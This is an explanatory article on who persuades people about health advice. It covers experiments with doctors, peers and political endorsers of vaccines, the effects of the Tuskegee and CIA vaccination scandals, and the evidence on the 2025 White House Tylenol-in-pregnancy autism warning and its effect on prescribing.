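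If single vaccines became available, two doses of MMR would become six injections, and six visits if parents followed the advice on spacing. Doctors warned in ABC News' *Why the MMR vaccine is given as one shot* (2026) that children would miss some of the doses. CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large 'malleable middle' on vaccine misinformation* reported that coverage among children starting school was already below the 95% target, at 92.5% in 2024–25. By mid-November 2026 the United States had recorded more than 5,400 measles cases that year, according to the Vaccine Integrity Project's *As measles spreads and holiday travel approaches*.

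The more immediate risk is that parents take the recommendation as a sign that the combined vaccine is dangerous, and postpone it while they wait for an alternative that doesn't exist. In October 2026, KFF reported that about half of parents believed spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, up from four in ten a year earlier (Medical Economics, 2025). The order may have contributed to the rise, but the two polls cannot separate its effect from that of everything else parents heard about vaccines in between, including the government's other statements about autism.

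## Who delivers the message: experiments with doctors, peers and politicians

The parents in the 2014 MMR trial did not know that most of the texts came from the CDC, so the trial could not show whether the source mattered. Outside experiments, people usually know who is advising them, and they may accept advice from their own doctor that they would reject from a government agency. Three large studies have tested specific messengers and measured what people did as well as what they intended to do. In Oakland, California, different doctors offered the same tests. The other two studies, one of a message from Czech doctors and one of a message from Donald Trump, compared the message with no message, so they cannot show whether another messenger would have been less effective.

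### Black men and Black doctors in Oakland

Black men in the US are less likely than white men to see a doctor or have a flu shot, and differences in insurance and education do not fully explain the gap. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) tested whether the doctor's race affects how much preventive care Black men accept. They recruited 1,374 men, mostly in Black barbershops, and opened a clinic on 11 Saturdays in late 2017 and early 2018. About half the men came, and 637 completed the visit.

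The clinic had 14 male doctors, six Black and eight white or Asian American. Each patient first sat alone with a tablet, which showed a photograph of his randomly assigned doctor and offered four checks: blood pressure, body mass index (BMI), and finger-prick blood tests for cholesterol and diabetes. It then offered a flu shot, with a payment of $5 or $10 for some men. Next he met the doctor, who encouraged him to have all five services, and he could change his choices.

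| Service | Chose it after meeting a non-Black doctor | Difference with a Black doctor, photograph only | Difference with a Black doctor, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72% | +2.5 points | +10.7 points |
| BMI | 60% | +2.3 points | +16.1 points |
| Diabetes test | 42% | +5.0 points | +20.4 points |
| Cholesterol test | 36% | +1.0 point | +25.6 points |
| Flu shot (no payment) | 18% | −0.9 points | +10.0 points |

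Seeing the doctor's photograph made no clear difference, but meeting the doctor did, especially for the blood tests. Non-Black doctors also persuaded some men to add a blood pressure or BMI check, but hardly any to add a cholesterol test.

With so few doctors, one or two unusually persuasive ones could have produced the gaps. To check, the researchers recalculated the gaps for all 3,003 ways of labelling six of the 14 doctors as Black. For the blood tests and the flu shot, at least 95% of these relabellings gave a smaller gap than the real one. For blood pressure and BMI, about a quarter gave a gap at least as large as the real one, so those two differences could be due to chance.

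A $10 payment also raised the share of men choosing the flu shot on the tablet from about 20% to almost 50%. But doctors still made a difference. Among men who had refused the shot despite a payment, Black doctors persuaded about 26% to have it.

Alsan and colleagues estimate that Black doctors could prevent 16 deaths from cardiovascular disease per 100,000 Black men a year, or 19% of the gap between Black and white men. This estimate is much less certain than the uptake figures, because it comes from simulations that assume every man with a worrying result gets the recommended treatment and sticks to it. The men who came were also poorer and less healthy than those who didn't, and all the doctors were men.

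Each participant could receive up to $85 in haircut vouchers and cash, including the payment for the flu shot. Applying the finding nationally would require many more Black doctors. Black men make up about 12% of American men but 3% of male doctors, and slightly fewer entered medical school in 2014 (515) than in 1978 (542).

### Telling Czechs what their doctors thought

People who trust doctors may still be wrong about what doctors think. In February 2021 the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join, surveyed its members about the COVID-19 vaccines. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. For *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues asked 2,101 Czech adults to guess these figures. The average guesses were 61% and 57%, and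 about nine in ten people guessed too low. The researchers suspect that news reports had made the profession look divided by giving equal time to both sides.

On 15 March 2021, researchers showed a random half of the adults in the study three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of doctors' support were 5 to 6 percentage points higher than the control group's, which modestly reduced an error of about 30 points.

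The researchers then asked both groups every three or four weeks whether they had been vaccinated. From July, when every adult could get a vaccine, until the end of November, uptake was 70–75% in the control group and 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts. That is one extra vaccinated person for every 23 to 29 who saw them. The 3.5-point estimate adjusts only for background variables that the researchers had chosen in advance. The 4.4-point estimate also adjusts for small differences between the groups before the experiment, such as how many people were already vaccinated.

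The control group had not caught up by the end of November, despite a severe wave of infections that month. People who had seen the charts were also about 4 points more likely to want a booster. Participants reported their own vaccinations, so the researchers had a second polling company ask them again. Only two people, one from each group, withdrew their claim to have been vaccinated. The researchers also asked for details from participants' official vaccination certificates, and found no sign that people who had seen the charts were exaggerating.

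The message was cheap because it needed only an online survey and three charts. A public campaign might achieve less, because members of a regular survey panel probably pay more attention to a chart than people scrolling online. Only 24% of the doctors contacted had replied to the Chamber, which could have made the consensus look stronger than it was, but 88% of Czech doctors were later vaccinated.

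The rise in uptake was almost as large as the average change in people's estimates, which is surprising if the charts worked only by correcting those estimates. A few people may have changed their minds a great deal, or the charts may also have worked as a plain recommendation from doctors.

Other experiments on expert consensus have had mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a small American experiment from 2015, found that telling people about the consensus made them more favourable to vaccines and less inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, which reports research from December 2021, found that people who thought scientists agreed were more likely to support vaccination, but found no evidence that this belief caused their support. Timing may explain why this result differs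 from the Czech one. In March 2021 most Czechs had not yet had the chance to be vaccinated, whereas people who were still unvaccinated that December had usually been turning the vaccine down for months.

Telling people about their peers' vaccination choices seems to have similar or smaller effects. Bartoš and colleagues cite a study in which learning about other people's plans to get vaccinated raised participants' own intentions by 1.9 points. In another, health workers who received a message mentioning vaccinated colleagues were about 3 points more likely to register for a vaccine.

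### Donald Trump's endorsement

By October 2021, 91% of Democrats but only 62% of Republicans had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Donald Trump had been vaccinated privately in January and had recommended the vaccine on Fox News in March, but he did little to publicise his support. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from August and September 2021 in which 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice on the vaccine, compared with only 23% for their own doctor's advice.

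The researchers edited the Fox clips into a 27-second YouTube advertisement, which viewers could skip after five seconds. They paid to show it in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from Trump-leaning counties with vaccination rates below 50%. It appeared 11.6 million times, to about 6 million people. Judging by CDC records, the average county that got the advertisement appears to have given 103 more first doses than counties that did not. That is about 104,000 extra doses in total for $96,000, or roughly one per dollar.

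The evidence for this effect is weak. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase, and found *p* = 0.097. If the advertisement had done nothing, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 fewer doses per county to about 260 more. When the researchers gave large counties more weight, the effect was not significant even at their looser threshold of 10%.

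The estimate implies one vaccination for every 58 people reached, although only 12% of showings ran to the end and many viewers must already have had a vaccine. As Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, advertisements usually have tiny effects on behaviour, so the true effect is probably smaller. Even at the low end of their 90% range, they put the cost at about $59 per dose, less than the $68 and $82 that other researchers estimated for state vaccine lotteries. Their claim that the campaign prevented 839 deaths assumes everyone who had a first dose completed the course.

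Survey experiments on political endorsements have had mixed results. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) tested a video of Trump's endorsement on some of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw it were 85% more likely than the control group to say "yes" rather than "no" to vaccination. This is a relative figure, so it does not show how many people changed their minds. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* found only mixed evidence, in an April 2021 trial, that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives.

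*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, ten conducted between 2020 and 2022 with a total of 85,191 American survey respondents. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, the researchers described a hypothetical vaccine to nearly 15,000 people. Adding that Trump endorsed it lowered the share who said they were likely to take it by 9.2 percentage points. His endorsement made Democrats less willing to take it and strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

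By April 2021 the researchers could survey only unvaccinated people, 7,249 in all. Joe Biden's endorsement lowered their intentions to get vaccinated by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's by 10.9, and none of the eight endorsements tested helped on average. Fauci's now had a small negative effect that could have been due to chance. People may have changed their view of him, but the sample had also changed, because those who trusted him most had probably already been vaccinated.

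These results do not rule out an effect of the Trump advertisement, which ran in Trump-leaning counties and often on Fox News. The same endorsement in a national campaign might have discouraged some Democrats from getting vaccinated, though few of them were still unvaccinated by then. Baxter-King and colleagues measured only intentions and, because they had to work quickly, did not preregister their analyses.

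### A trusted doctor or strong evidence

An agency that people distrust cannot easily change its reputation, but it can give better evidence. *The doctor knows or the evidence shows* (Kikut, 2023) tested whether evidence and trust can substitute for each other. In an online experiment, 398 American parents read a fictional doctor's recommendation of the COVID-19 vaccine for children. In one version, the doctor appealed to trust by mentioning that her own children had been vaccinated. In another, she gave evidence, including an efficacy of over 91% and serious side effects in fewer than 0.01% of children. A third version combined the two, and the control group read only a one-sentence recommendation.

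| What the doctor added | How persuasive parents thought the message was (1–6) | Favourable beliefs about the vaccine (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.67 | 4.24 |
| Her own children's vaccination | 4.36 | 4.98 |
| Evidence | 4.39 | 4.80 |
| Both | 4.44 | 4.92 |

Adding either evidence or a personal story helped, and using both was no better than using one. Kikut explains this by the theory that people rely on trust as a shortcut when they have no evidence to judge. Length may also have mattered, because the three fuller messages were all about 520 characters long and the control was a single sentence. The combined message also contained shorter versions of both the evidence and the personal story.

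The experiment provides little evidence about parents who distrust doctors. Participants who read nothing about the doctor's children still rated her trustworthiness at 4.64 out of 6, so most started with moderate trust. The experiment also did not record whether anyone had a child vaccinated.

Some of Baxter-King and colleagues' experiments show that facts can persuade both Democrats and Republicans. In October 2022 the researchers told vaccinated people who had not had a booster about the expected winter surge and the protection that vaccines and boosters gave. Intentions to have the booster rose by more than 8 points, with similar increases in both parties. But everyone in that experiment had already accepted the first course of the vaccine. In other experiments, information had no effect on supporters of either party.

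*From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, a 2026 review by De Maria, Branda and colleagues, argues that information is not enough once trust has gone, and that trust in institutions is among the strongest predictors of vaccination. Most of its evidence is correlational and cannot show whether distrust leads people to refuse vaccines or dislike of vaccines leads them to distrust the agencies that recommend them. The reviewers also selected their studies by judgement rather than by a protocol fixed in advance. It is therefore plausible that facts can partly make up for low trust, but nobody has shown this in the people who trust least.

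### After the Tuskegee disclosure

Researchers cannot ethically destroy people's trust in medicine as an experiment, but governments have destroyed it through their own actions. For 40 years the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the course of the disease. The press exposed the study in 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, estimated the effects of the disclosure by comparing three differences:

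1. They measured how older Black men's health and use of doctors changed after 1972.
2. They compared this with the change in other groups over the same years, to remove trends that affected everyone.
3. They checked whether the remaining difference was larger closer to Tuskegee, where men were more likely to identify with the victims.

Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker found that the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study was associated with more distrust of medicine, fewer visits to doctors and hospitals, and more deaths among older Black men. They estimated that it reduced Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

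The method works only if nothing else after 1972 harmed older Black men more the closer they lived to Tuskegee. Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reexamined the data and concluded that the analysis relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and gave no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised Black men's mortality. He accepts that the study could plausibly have created mistrust. The estimated loss of 1.5 years is therefore disputed. It is also harder to establish than a fall in visits to doctors, because many steps lie between a news story and a death.

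The memory of Tuskegee may still affect patients' decisions. One patient in Alsan and colleagues' experiment at the Oakland clinic refused the flu shot out of "fear of being experimented on".

### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign there, hoping to collect DNA from children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know the campaign's real purpose, and it is unclear whether they got any samples. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the scheme on 11 July. The Pakistani Taliban then accused vaccinators of spying for the CIA and claimed that polio campaigns were a plot to sterilise Muslims.

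*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) used children's dates of birth and vaccination records to measure the effect on vaccination rates. It compared children who had finished their first months of vaccinations before the news broke with younger children who had not, and looked at how this difference varied with a district's support for Islamist parties. Parents in districts with strong support were more likely to hear the Taliban's claims and believe them. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with high support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with low support (the 10th).

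The fall seems to reflect parents' choices rather than a shortage of vaccinators. According to Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, vaccination drives were about equally intensive in both kinds of district, and parents in the more affected districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor. Vaccination fell more among girls, which fits the rumour about sterilisation. Polio cases rose more in districts with strong Islamist support.

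The estimate covers only the difference between districts. If the news made parents everywhere a little warier, the method would not detect it, so the total damage could have been larger. The study also cannot separate the effect of the CIA's deception from the effect of the Taliban's propaganda, which followed almost at once and cited the deception. Because the propaganda drew on a true story, health officials could not answer it by correcting a false belief, as they could with MMR and autism. In 2013 the heads of 12 American schools of public health protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

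### Why some messengers persuade

**Shared identity.** The doctors' photographs did not change the choices of the men in Oakland, as they would have if the men had simply preferred a doctor from their own group. Sharing an age group or level of education with the doctor made no clear difference either, though the researchers had not assigned doctors on that basis. The conversation did matter, and men with a Black doctor were about 10 percentage points more likely to try to discuss other matters. Doctors often noted that a patient had "initially refused but agreed after counseling". Alsan and colleagues conclude that Black patients and Black doctors communicated better with each other. The doctors had no script, so the experiment cannot show whether Black doctors explained things differently or whether the men found the same explanation easier to believe.

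**Perceived expertise** explains little of the Oakland result. Patients rated both groups of doctors equally highly, and the doctors had similar experience and had attended similarly ranked medical schools. Alsan and colleagues also asked 1,490 Black and white men elsewhere to choose between doctors. About half chose a doctor of their own race as the best qualified, but nearly 65% of the Black men and 70% of the white men did when asked who would understand their concerns. Expertise cannot explain any effect of Trump's endorsement either.

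The rumours in Pakistan were about what the vaccinators wanted, but they also called the vaccine harmful. Perceived motive could therefore explain what happened there, but parents could also have refused the vaccine even if they had no opinion of the vaccinators. In Kikut's experiment, the doctor who mentioned her children scored higher for trustworthiness (5.35 out of 6 against 4.64). She told parents that she was a parent, that she meant well, and that she had followed her own advice. The experiment cannot show which of these persuaded people.

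The Czech experiment offers the best support for the explanation that people respond to news about what experts do. The charts raised uptake among people who had underestimated doctors' support for vaccination but had no consistent effect on those who had overestimated it. If the charts had worked only as a general reminder to get vaccinated, they should have affected both groups. However, this analysis was exploratory. The charts also showed doctors' opinions, their own vaccinations and their recommendations together, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

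The Trump advertisement could have worked in the same way, by telling viewers something they did not know, or through loyalty to him. If loyalty were the reason, the effect should have been largest in the counties where he was most popular. Instead, the estimated effect was about 259 doses per county larger where he had won less than 69% of the vote, though this difference is also uncertain. Larsen and colleagues suggest that pressure from neighbours may have outweighed the message in the most conservative places. That autumn, crowds at Trump's own events booed him for recommending the vaccine. The researchers did not test the same advertisement with another speaker, and they accept that a good advertisement without a politician might have worked as well.

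## The 2025 White House warning about Tylenol in pregnancy

Donald Trump's advertisement for the COVID-19 vaccine had at best a small effect. Speaking at the White House on 22 September 2025, he told pregnant women not to take Tylenol, the main American brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain), saying it raised the risk of autism in their children. Emergency departments began giving pregnant women less of it almost immediately, in a year when Americans' trust in federal health advice fell steeply.

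### The briefing and the FDA's letter

Trump announced in the Roosevelt Room (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Children's Health and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025) that the FDA would notify doctors of a "very increased risk of autism" (Scientific American, *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted*, 2026). He said "Don't take Tylenol" around a dozen times (WHYY, *Trump promotes unproven ties between Tylenol, vaccines and autism*, 2025). According to Good Morning America, he urged women to "fight like hell" not to take the drug, but accepted that some would have to. PolitiFact gave its worst rating to his claim that there was "no downside" to going without it, because untreated fever in pregnancy can lead to miscarriage and premature birth.

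The FDA issued a news release that day, and its commissioner wrote to the country's doctors in *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy* (Makary, 2025). Both were far more cautious than the briefing.

| | Trump at the briefing | The FDA's letter and news release |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the link | A "very increased risk" | Use "may be associated with" autism and ADHD, but nobody has established a causal link and some studies disagree |
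| Advice | Don't take it unless you can't "tough it out" | Doctors should consider minimising its use for routine low-grade fevers |
| Cost of going without | None | High fevers can harm the child, and so can aspirin and ibuprofen |

Makary also told doctors that acetaminophen was the safest painkiller and fever reducer a pregnant woman could buy without a prescription. CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol* describes the FDA's letter as a substantial correction of the briefing. But the letter was for doctors, and most patients would have heard only the president.

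The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, made a stronger claim than the FDA did. According to The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, HHS announced that long-term use, especially late in pregnancy, may *cause* autism. Two days later, plaintiffs suing over Tylenol sent a federal appeals court the HHS press release, *President Trump, Secretary Kennedy Announce Bold Actions to Tackle Autism Epidemic* (2025).

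Neither FDA text contained a number, so a doctor who read both could not have told a patient from them whether the possible increase was 5% or 500%, or how common autism is. The agency also said it had begun the process of changing the drug's label. By March 2026 the label had not changed, according to NHPR's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026).

### The studies officials cited

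Researchers had reported the association before the administration's warning. The FDA named two American studies that had found it, the Nurses' Health Study II and the Boston Birth Cohort. The Boston researchers measured traces of the drug in umbilical cord blood, which show what a mother took shortly before the birth but not how much she used over nine months. Three of the six studies linked in the HHS fact sheet reported an association with a diagnosis of autism or ADHD, according to MedShadow's *Will Taking Tylenol During Pregnancy Harm Your Baby?*. A month before the briefing, a review of 46 studies concluded that exposed children may face a higher risk, according to PsyPost's *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy linked to higher risk of autism*.

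HHS also relied on a "consensus statement" calling for pregnant women to use less of the drug. The Medical Letter notes that no professional organisation has endorsed the statement, and that critics accuse its writers of misrepresenting the studies they cite.

The dispute is about what causes the association. Women take acetaminophen in pregnancy for fever, infection, migraine or other pain, and several of these may affect the fetus. Epidemiologists use the term *confounding by indication* when harm caused by the reason for taking a drug is attributed to the drug. In *A New Tylenol Study Doesn’t Show What the Headlines May Claim*, the physician Gounder calls it one of the oldest headaches in drug safety research.

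### Nine more children in 10,000

In one of the largest studies, published in *JAMA* in 2024, Ahlqvist, Lee and colleagues followed 2,480,797 children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. About 186,000 of them had mothers with a record of using the drug in pregnancy. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review article on how to communicate this risk, gives the main percentages.

- Autism in children whose mothers did not use the drug: 1.33%
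- Autism in children whose mothers did: 1.42%
- Absolute risk increase: 0.09 percentage points, or 9 children in 10,000
- Relative increase: about 5% (a hazard ratio of 1.05)

Dividing the two percentages gives an increase of 7% instead of 5%, because the percentages count diagnoses by the age of ten and the hazard ratio covers the whole follow-up. Even if the drug caused the entire difference, about 1,100 women would have to take it for one more child to be diagnosed. An increase of 5% is much smaller than the doubling of risk in the 1995 pill warning, and it is hard to reconcile with the word "very".

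When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared siblings, they found no increase in autism (hazard ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). A doctor could explain this to a patient in two sentences: "Of 10,000 Swedish children whose mothers took the drug, 142 had autism, compared with 133 of 10,000 whose mothers did not. Researchers found no difference when they compared brothers and sisters."

The absolute increase depends on the baseline rate. Autism diagnoses are more common in some countries than in the Swedish data. In a recent Danish study, 3.0% of unexposed children had a diagnosis. At that baseline, a 5% relative increase would mean 15 more diagnosed children in every 10,000.

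### Why researchers compare siblings

Suppose that acetaminophen has no effect on autism. Imagine 10,000 mothers who often have migraines and whose genes give each child a 2% chance of autism, and 10,000 healthier mothers whose children have a 1% chance. While pregnant, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second take the drug. Of the 10,000 children whose mothers took it, 160 will have autism (120 from the first group and 40 from the second). Of the 10,000 others, 140 will. The drug appears to raise the risk by 14%, although the difference comes entirely from the mothers' genes.

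When a mother takes the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, both children have the same 2% chance, or the same 1%, so comparing them removes the false increase. Siblings also share a home and, usually, a family doctor who is quick or slow to refer a child for assessment. If the drug caused autism, the exposed sibling should still be diagnosed more often.

Three more studies of this kind appeared within a year of the briefing. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* reports the Danish study, CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD* reports the one from Hong Kong, and Gounder reports the one from Taiwan. Drug Topics' *Study Finds No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen Use and Autism, ADHD* (2026) gives the hazard ratio for the Hong Kong study.

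| Study | Children | Hazard ratio for autism, all children | Hazard ratio for autism, siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2024 | 2.48 million | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Taiwan, March 2026 | 2.09 million | 1.06 | No association |
| Denmark, April 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Hong Kong, June 2026 | 124,333 | – | 1.00 |

The Danish sibling estimate of 1.09 has a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.27, so it could easily be due to chance. The raw percentages in the Danish data are also misleading. Only 1.8% of the exposed children had autism, compared with 3.0% of the others, which looks like a 40% reduction. But the exposed children were probably younger on average and had had less time to get a diagnosis. The apparent protection disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the differences between the groups.

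epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports that in Taiwan the drug seemed to raise the risk of autism by 75% in families where only the older sibling was exposed, and to lower it by 26% in families where only the younger one was. A drug cannot plausibly harm older siblings and protect younger ones. This pattern would appear if older siblings were more likely to have a diagnosis whatever their mothers took, perhaps because researchers had followed them for longer. The reassuring average for Taiwan therefore combines two biased estimates and deserves less weight than the Swedish result.

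Gounder describes other weaknesses of sibling studies that Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, has listed. These studies cover only families in which the mother's use changed between pregnancies, and they can't account for a fever that occurred in one pregnancy and not the other. The fever objection does little to help the case against the drug, because if fever raises the risk of autism, failing to account for it would make the drug look more harmful, yet the sibling estimates are close to 1.

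His point about over-the-counter use is more serious. The Danish and Hong Kong researchers had only prescription records, so many of the mothers they counted as unexposed may have bought the drug in a shop. Only 2.1% of the Danish children counted as exposed, although the drug is one of the most widely used medicines in pregnancy. Mixing the groups pulls a hazard ratio towards 1 and could hide a small effect. The Danish researchers concluded that an increase of more than 12% was unlikely, which at their baseline would be 36 more children in 10,000. It is therefore hard to rule out a small effect, though a large one is very unlikely.

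*Yet Another Review Clears Acetaminophen of Autism, ADHD Risk* describes a meta-analysis that also found no link with autism when it included only sibling comparisons. Doctors have another reason not to wait for certainty, because untreated fever and the alternative painkillers have better-established risks.

### Orders in emergency departments

Two American physicians, Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett, measured how prescribing changed after the briefing and published the results in *The Lancet* in March 2026. They used Cosmos, a database of electronic health records from more than 1,600 hospitals. In an *interrupted time series* analysis, they used data from the 12 weeks before the briefing to project how often emergency doctors would have ordered acetaminophen for pregnant women without it. They then compared this projection with the actual orders until early December.

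CIDRAP's *Tylenol use in pregnant women visiting ED dropped* reports that orders were 10% below the projection over the whole period. They were 16% below in the first month and 20% below in the third week. The overall difference was 22.5 orders per 1,000 visits, which implies an expected rate of about 225 and an actual rate of a little over 200. Across the 88,857 visits by pregnant women in the data, that is about 2,000 fewer orders than projected.

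The researchers had two sets of controls, which make the briefing the most likely cause:

- Non-pregnant women of the same age made 853,216 visits, and their acetaminophen orders did not change significantly. A shortage of the drug or a mild season for infections would have affected them too.
- Orders of opioids and intravenous fluids for pregnant women did not change significantly either. If fewer pregnant women had come in with severe pain or dehydration, these orders should have fallen as well.

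The study wasn't randomised, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't prove causation. Their model also didn't account for the usual rise in acetaminophen use in late autumn, which may explain part of the recovery by December, according to epocrates' *White House autism stance tied to acetaminophen, leucovorin prescribing shifts* (2026). The estimate of the early drop's size is therefore more reliable than the estimate of when it ended.

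An order also depends on both the patient and the doctor. A patient may have refused the drug, or a doctor may not have offered it, and the records don't show which. Barnett, quoted in Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026), thinks that doctors "were either influenced themselves or pushed by patients".

Faust told NHPR that thousands of women had gone without pain control or fever reduction when they needed it. That goes somewhat further than his data. The number of missing orders is about right, but the study did not record what these women received instead, or whether any of them or their babies came to harm. Some may have had a mild fever that would have passed without treatment, a case in which the FDA had advised restraint. The study could also understate the warning's effect, because it omits women deciding whether to take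 acetaminophen at home, where most use happens. Kenvue, which makes Tylenol, told investors that consumption had "improved" in December, which suggests that sales had dipped too.

The same briefing promoted leucovorin, a form of folate, as a treatment for autism. New prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 rose to 71% above the projection, and in the second week they more than doubled. They had not fallen back when the study ended. Trials had given only preliminary, mixed results, and in January 2026 a journal retracted the largest, a trial of 77 children, because of errors in its analysis. About 72% of the prescriptions went to children with an autism diagnosis, who make up 4% of the children in the database. Brown University's announcement gives the rise only in relative terms, so readers can't tell how many children began taking the drug.

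In Inside Medicine's *Our study finds Tylenol use dropped after White House autism event*, Faust adds that a shortage of leucovorin followed. Cancer patients need the drug for several chemotherapy regimens.

### What people believed afterwards

In the two weeks after the briefing, people searched Google for acetaminophen together with autism or pregnancy at more than 13 times the expected rate, while searches for multivitamins and an allergy drug stayed flat. These searches show interest, but a woman who searched may have found a page that reassured her.

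In a KFF survey in September 2025, only 4% of adults said it was "definitely true" that taking Tylenol in pregnancy increases the risk of autism, and 35% said it was "definitely false", according to eMarketer's *Tylenol use dropped among pregnant women after Trump administration autism claims*. Another 30% said it was "probably true", and 30% said it was "probably false".

A much larger survey, of 30,288 American adults, followed between 18 December 2025 and 27 January 2026. Psychiatric News' *Autism Misinformation Remains Prevalent* (2026) reports that 23.1% thought acetaminophen use in pregnancy probably or definitely raises the risk of autism, and 26.6% thought the same of childhood vaccines. Men were more likely than women to hold at least one of the two beliefs, Black participants were more likely than white participants, and older people were less likely than younger people.

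The figures of 34% and 23% don't show that belief fell over the winter, because the surveys asked the question differently. KFF offered four answers and made people choose a side, while the later survey used a five-point scale with a middle option for those who were unsure. Neither survey includes data from before the briefing, so they don't show how many people it persuaded. Still, nearly a quarter of adults is a large share to believe a claim that the sibling studies don't support. In the later survey, only 16.5% knew that boys have a higher risk of autism than girls, a difference that researchers have documented for decades.

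### "Linked with" and "increases the risk of"

Scientists use "linked with" or "associated with" when two things occur together and nobody has shown that one causes the other. "Increases the risk of" is a causal claim. So it is defensible to say that acetaminophen use in pregnancy is linked with autism, since the association appears in whole populations, but the claim that it increases the risk of autism has little support.

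Readers without a college education seem to miss the difference. *Tylenol and Autism* (2026) describes an online experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave 1,957 adults one of three versions of the claim, each with different causal language. About 650 people were assigned to each version. The wording had no effect among the 915 participants without a college education.

With about 305 of these people reading each version, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points but might miss a smaller one. The result may also mean that these participants read "linked with" as a polite way of saying "causes", or that they had made up their minds about Tylenol from the news and paid no attention to the verb.

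Either explanation is a problem for the FDA's news release, because its description of the evidence differed from Trump's mainly in the phrase "may be associated with." A reader who skips over that phrase will come away with the president's claim. The agency also included a full sentence saying that nobody had established a causal relationship, which is harder to overlook than a choice of verb. It left out the sibling result, which would have been clearer still.

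### Falling trust and changing care

The Harvard poll that recorded declining trust in state and local health agencies found a much larger decline for the CDC. The share of adults who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later. That drop of 27 percentage points compares with 14 for state agencies and 12 for local ones. Trust in the CDC rose slightly among Republicans, so it must have fallen by more than 27 points among everyone else.

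Besides the Tylenol briefing, that year's events included the CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism and its blocked attempt to cut the childhood vaccine schedule. Two polls a year apart can't show which of these events reduced trust in the CDC most. Trust in state and local agencies fell less, which suggests that people partly distinguished between the federal government and officials closer to home, many of whom kept recommending the old schedule.

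The federal warning had an effect even though the public was losing faith in federal health advice. One reason is that it had to influence only a few people. Doctors wrote about a tenth fewer orders for the drug than expected, and half of adults still trusted the CDC. If the women who avoided the drug came mostly from that half, the two findings don't conflict. Faust and Barnett could not check whether orders fell further in Republican areas because health records don't show how patients vote, but someone who knew the hospitals' locations could.

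The poll also asked about a different source from the president and the FDA, who issued the warning. In endorsement experiments in 2020, Trump's support for a vaccine made strong Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing.

Distrust of officials may even have made the warning more persuasive. Someone who suspects officials of hiding the dangers of medicines has good reason to doubt them when they call a drug safe, but much less when they call it harmful. Avoiding a pill also feels like the cautious choice, as refusing the vaccine did to some of Ritov and Baron's participants. A woman who takes Tylenol and later has an autistic child may blame herself for taking it, whereas harm from an untreated fever would seem to come from the illness. The FDA encouraged this thinking when it said in its news release that the "precautionary principle" might lead many women to avoid the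 drug. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Tylenol warning, and it can't account for leucovorin, where parents responded by giving their children a new drug, probably more out of hope for a treatment than out of caution.

Polls of public trust don't show how doctors will respond. An emergency physician who thinks the claim is baseless may still prefer not to argue with a frightened patient, or may worry about being sued. The legal worry has some basis, since Texas has sued Kenvue and Johnson & Johnson, the drug's former seller, accusing them of failing to warn women about autism. Gounder reports that a judge has let the case go ahead.

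The speed of the change suggests that attention mattered as much as trust. Orders fell within a day of the briefing, when the claim was all over the news, and were returning to normal by December. Medical organisations objected immediately, but the new sibling studies appeared only the following spring, too late for most of the women who had gone without the drug in the emergency department. Caleb Alexander, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NHPR that it usually takes more than one event to change prescribing for good.
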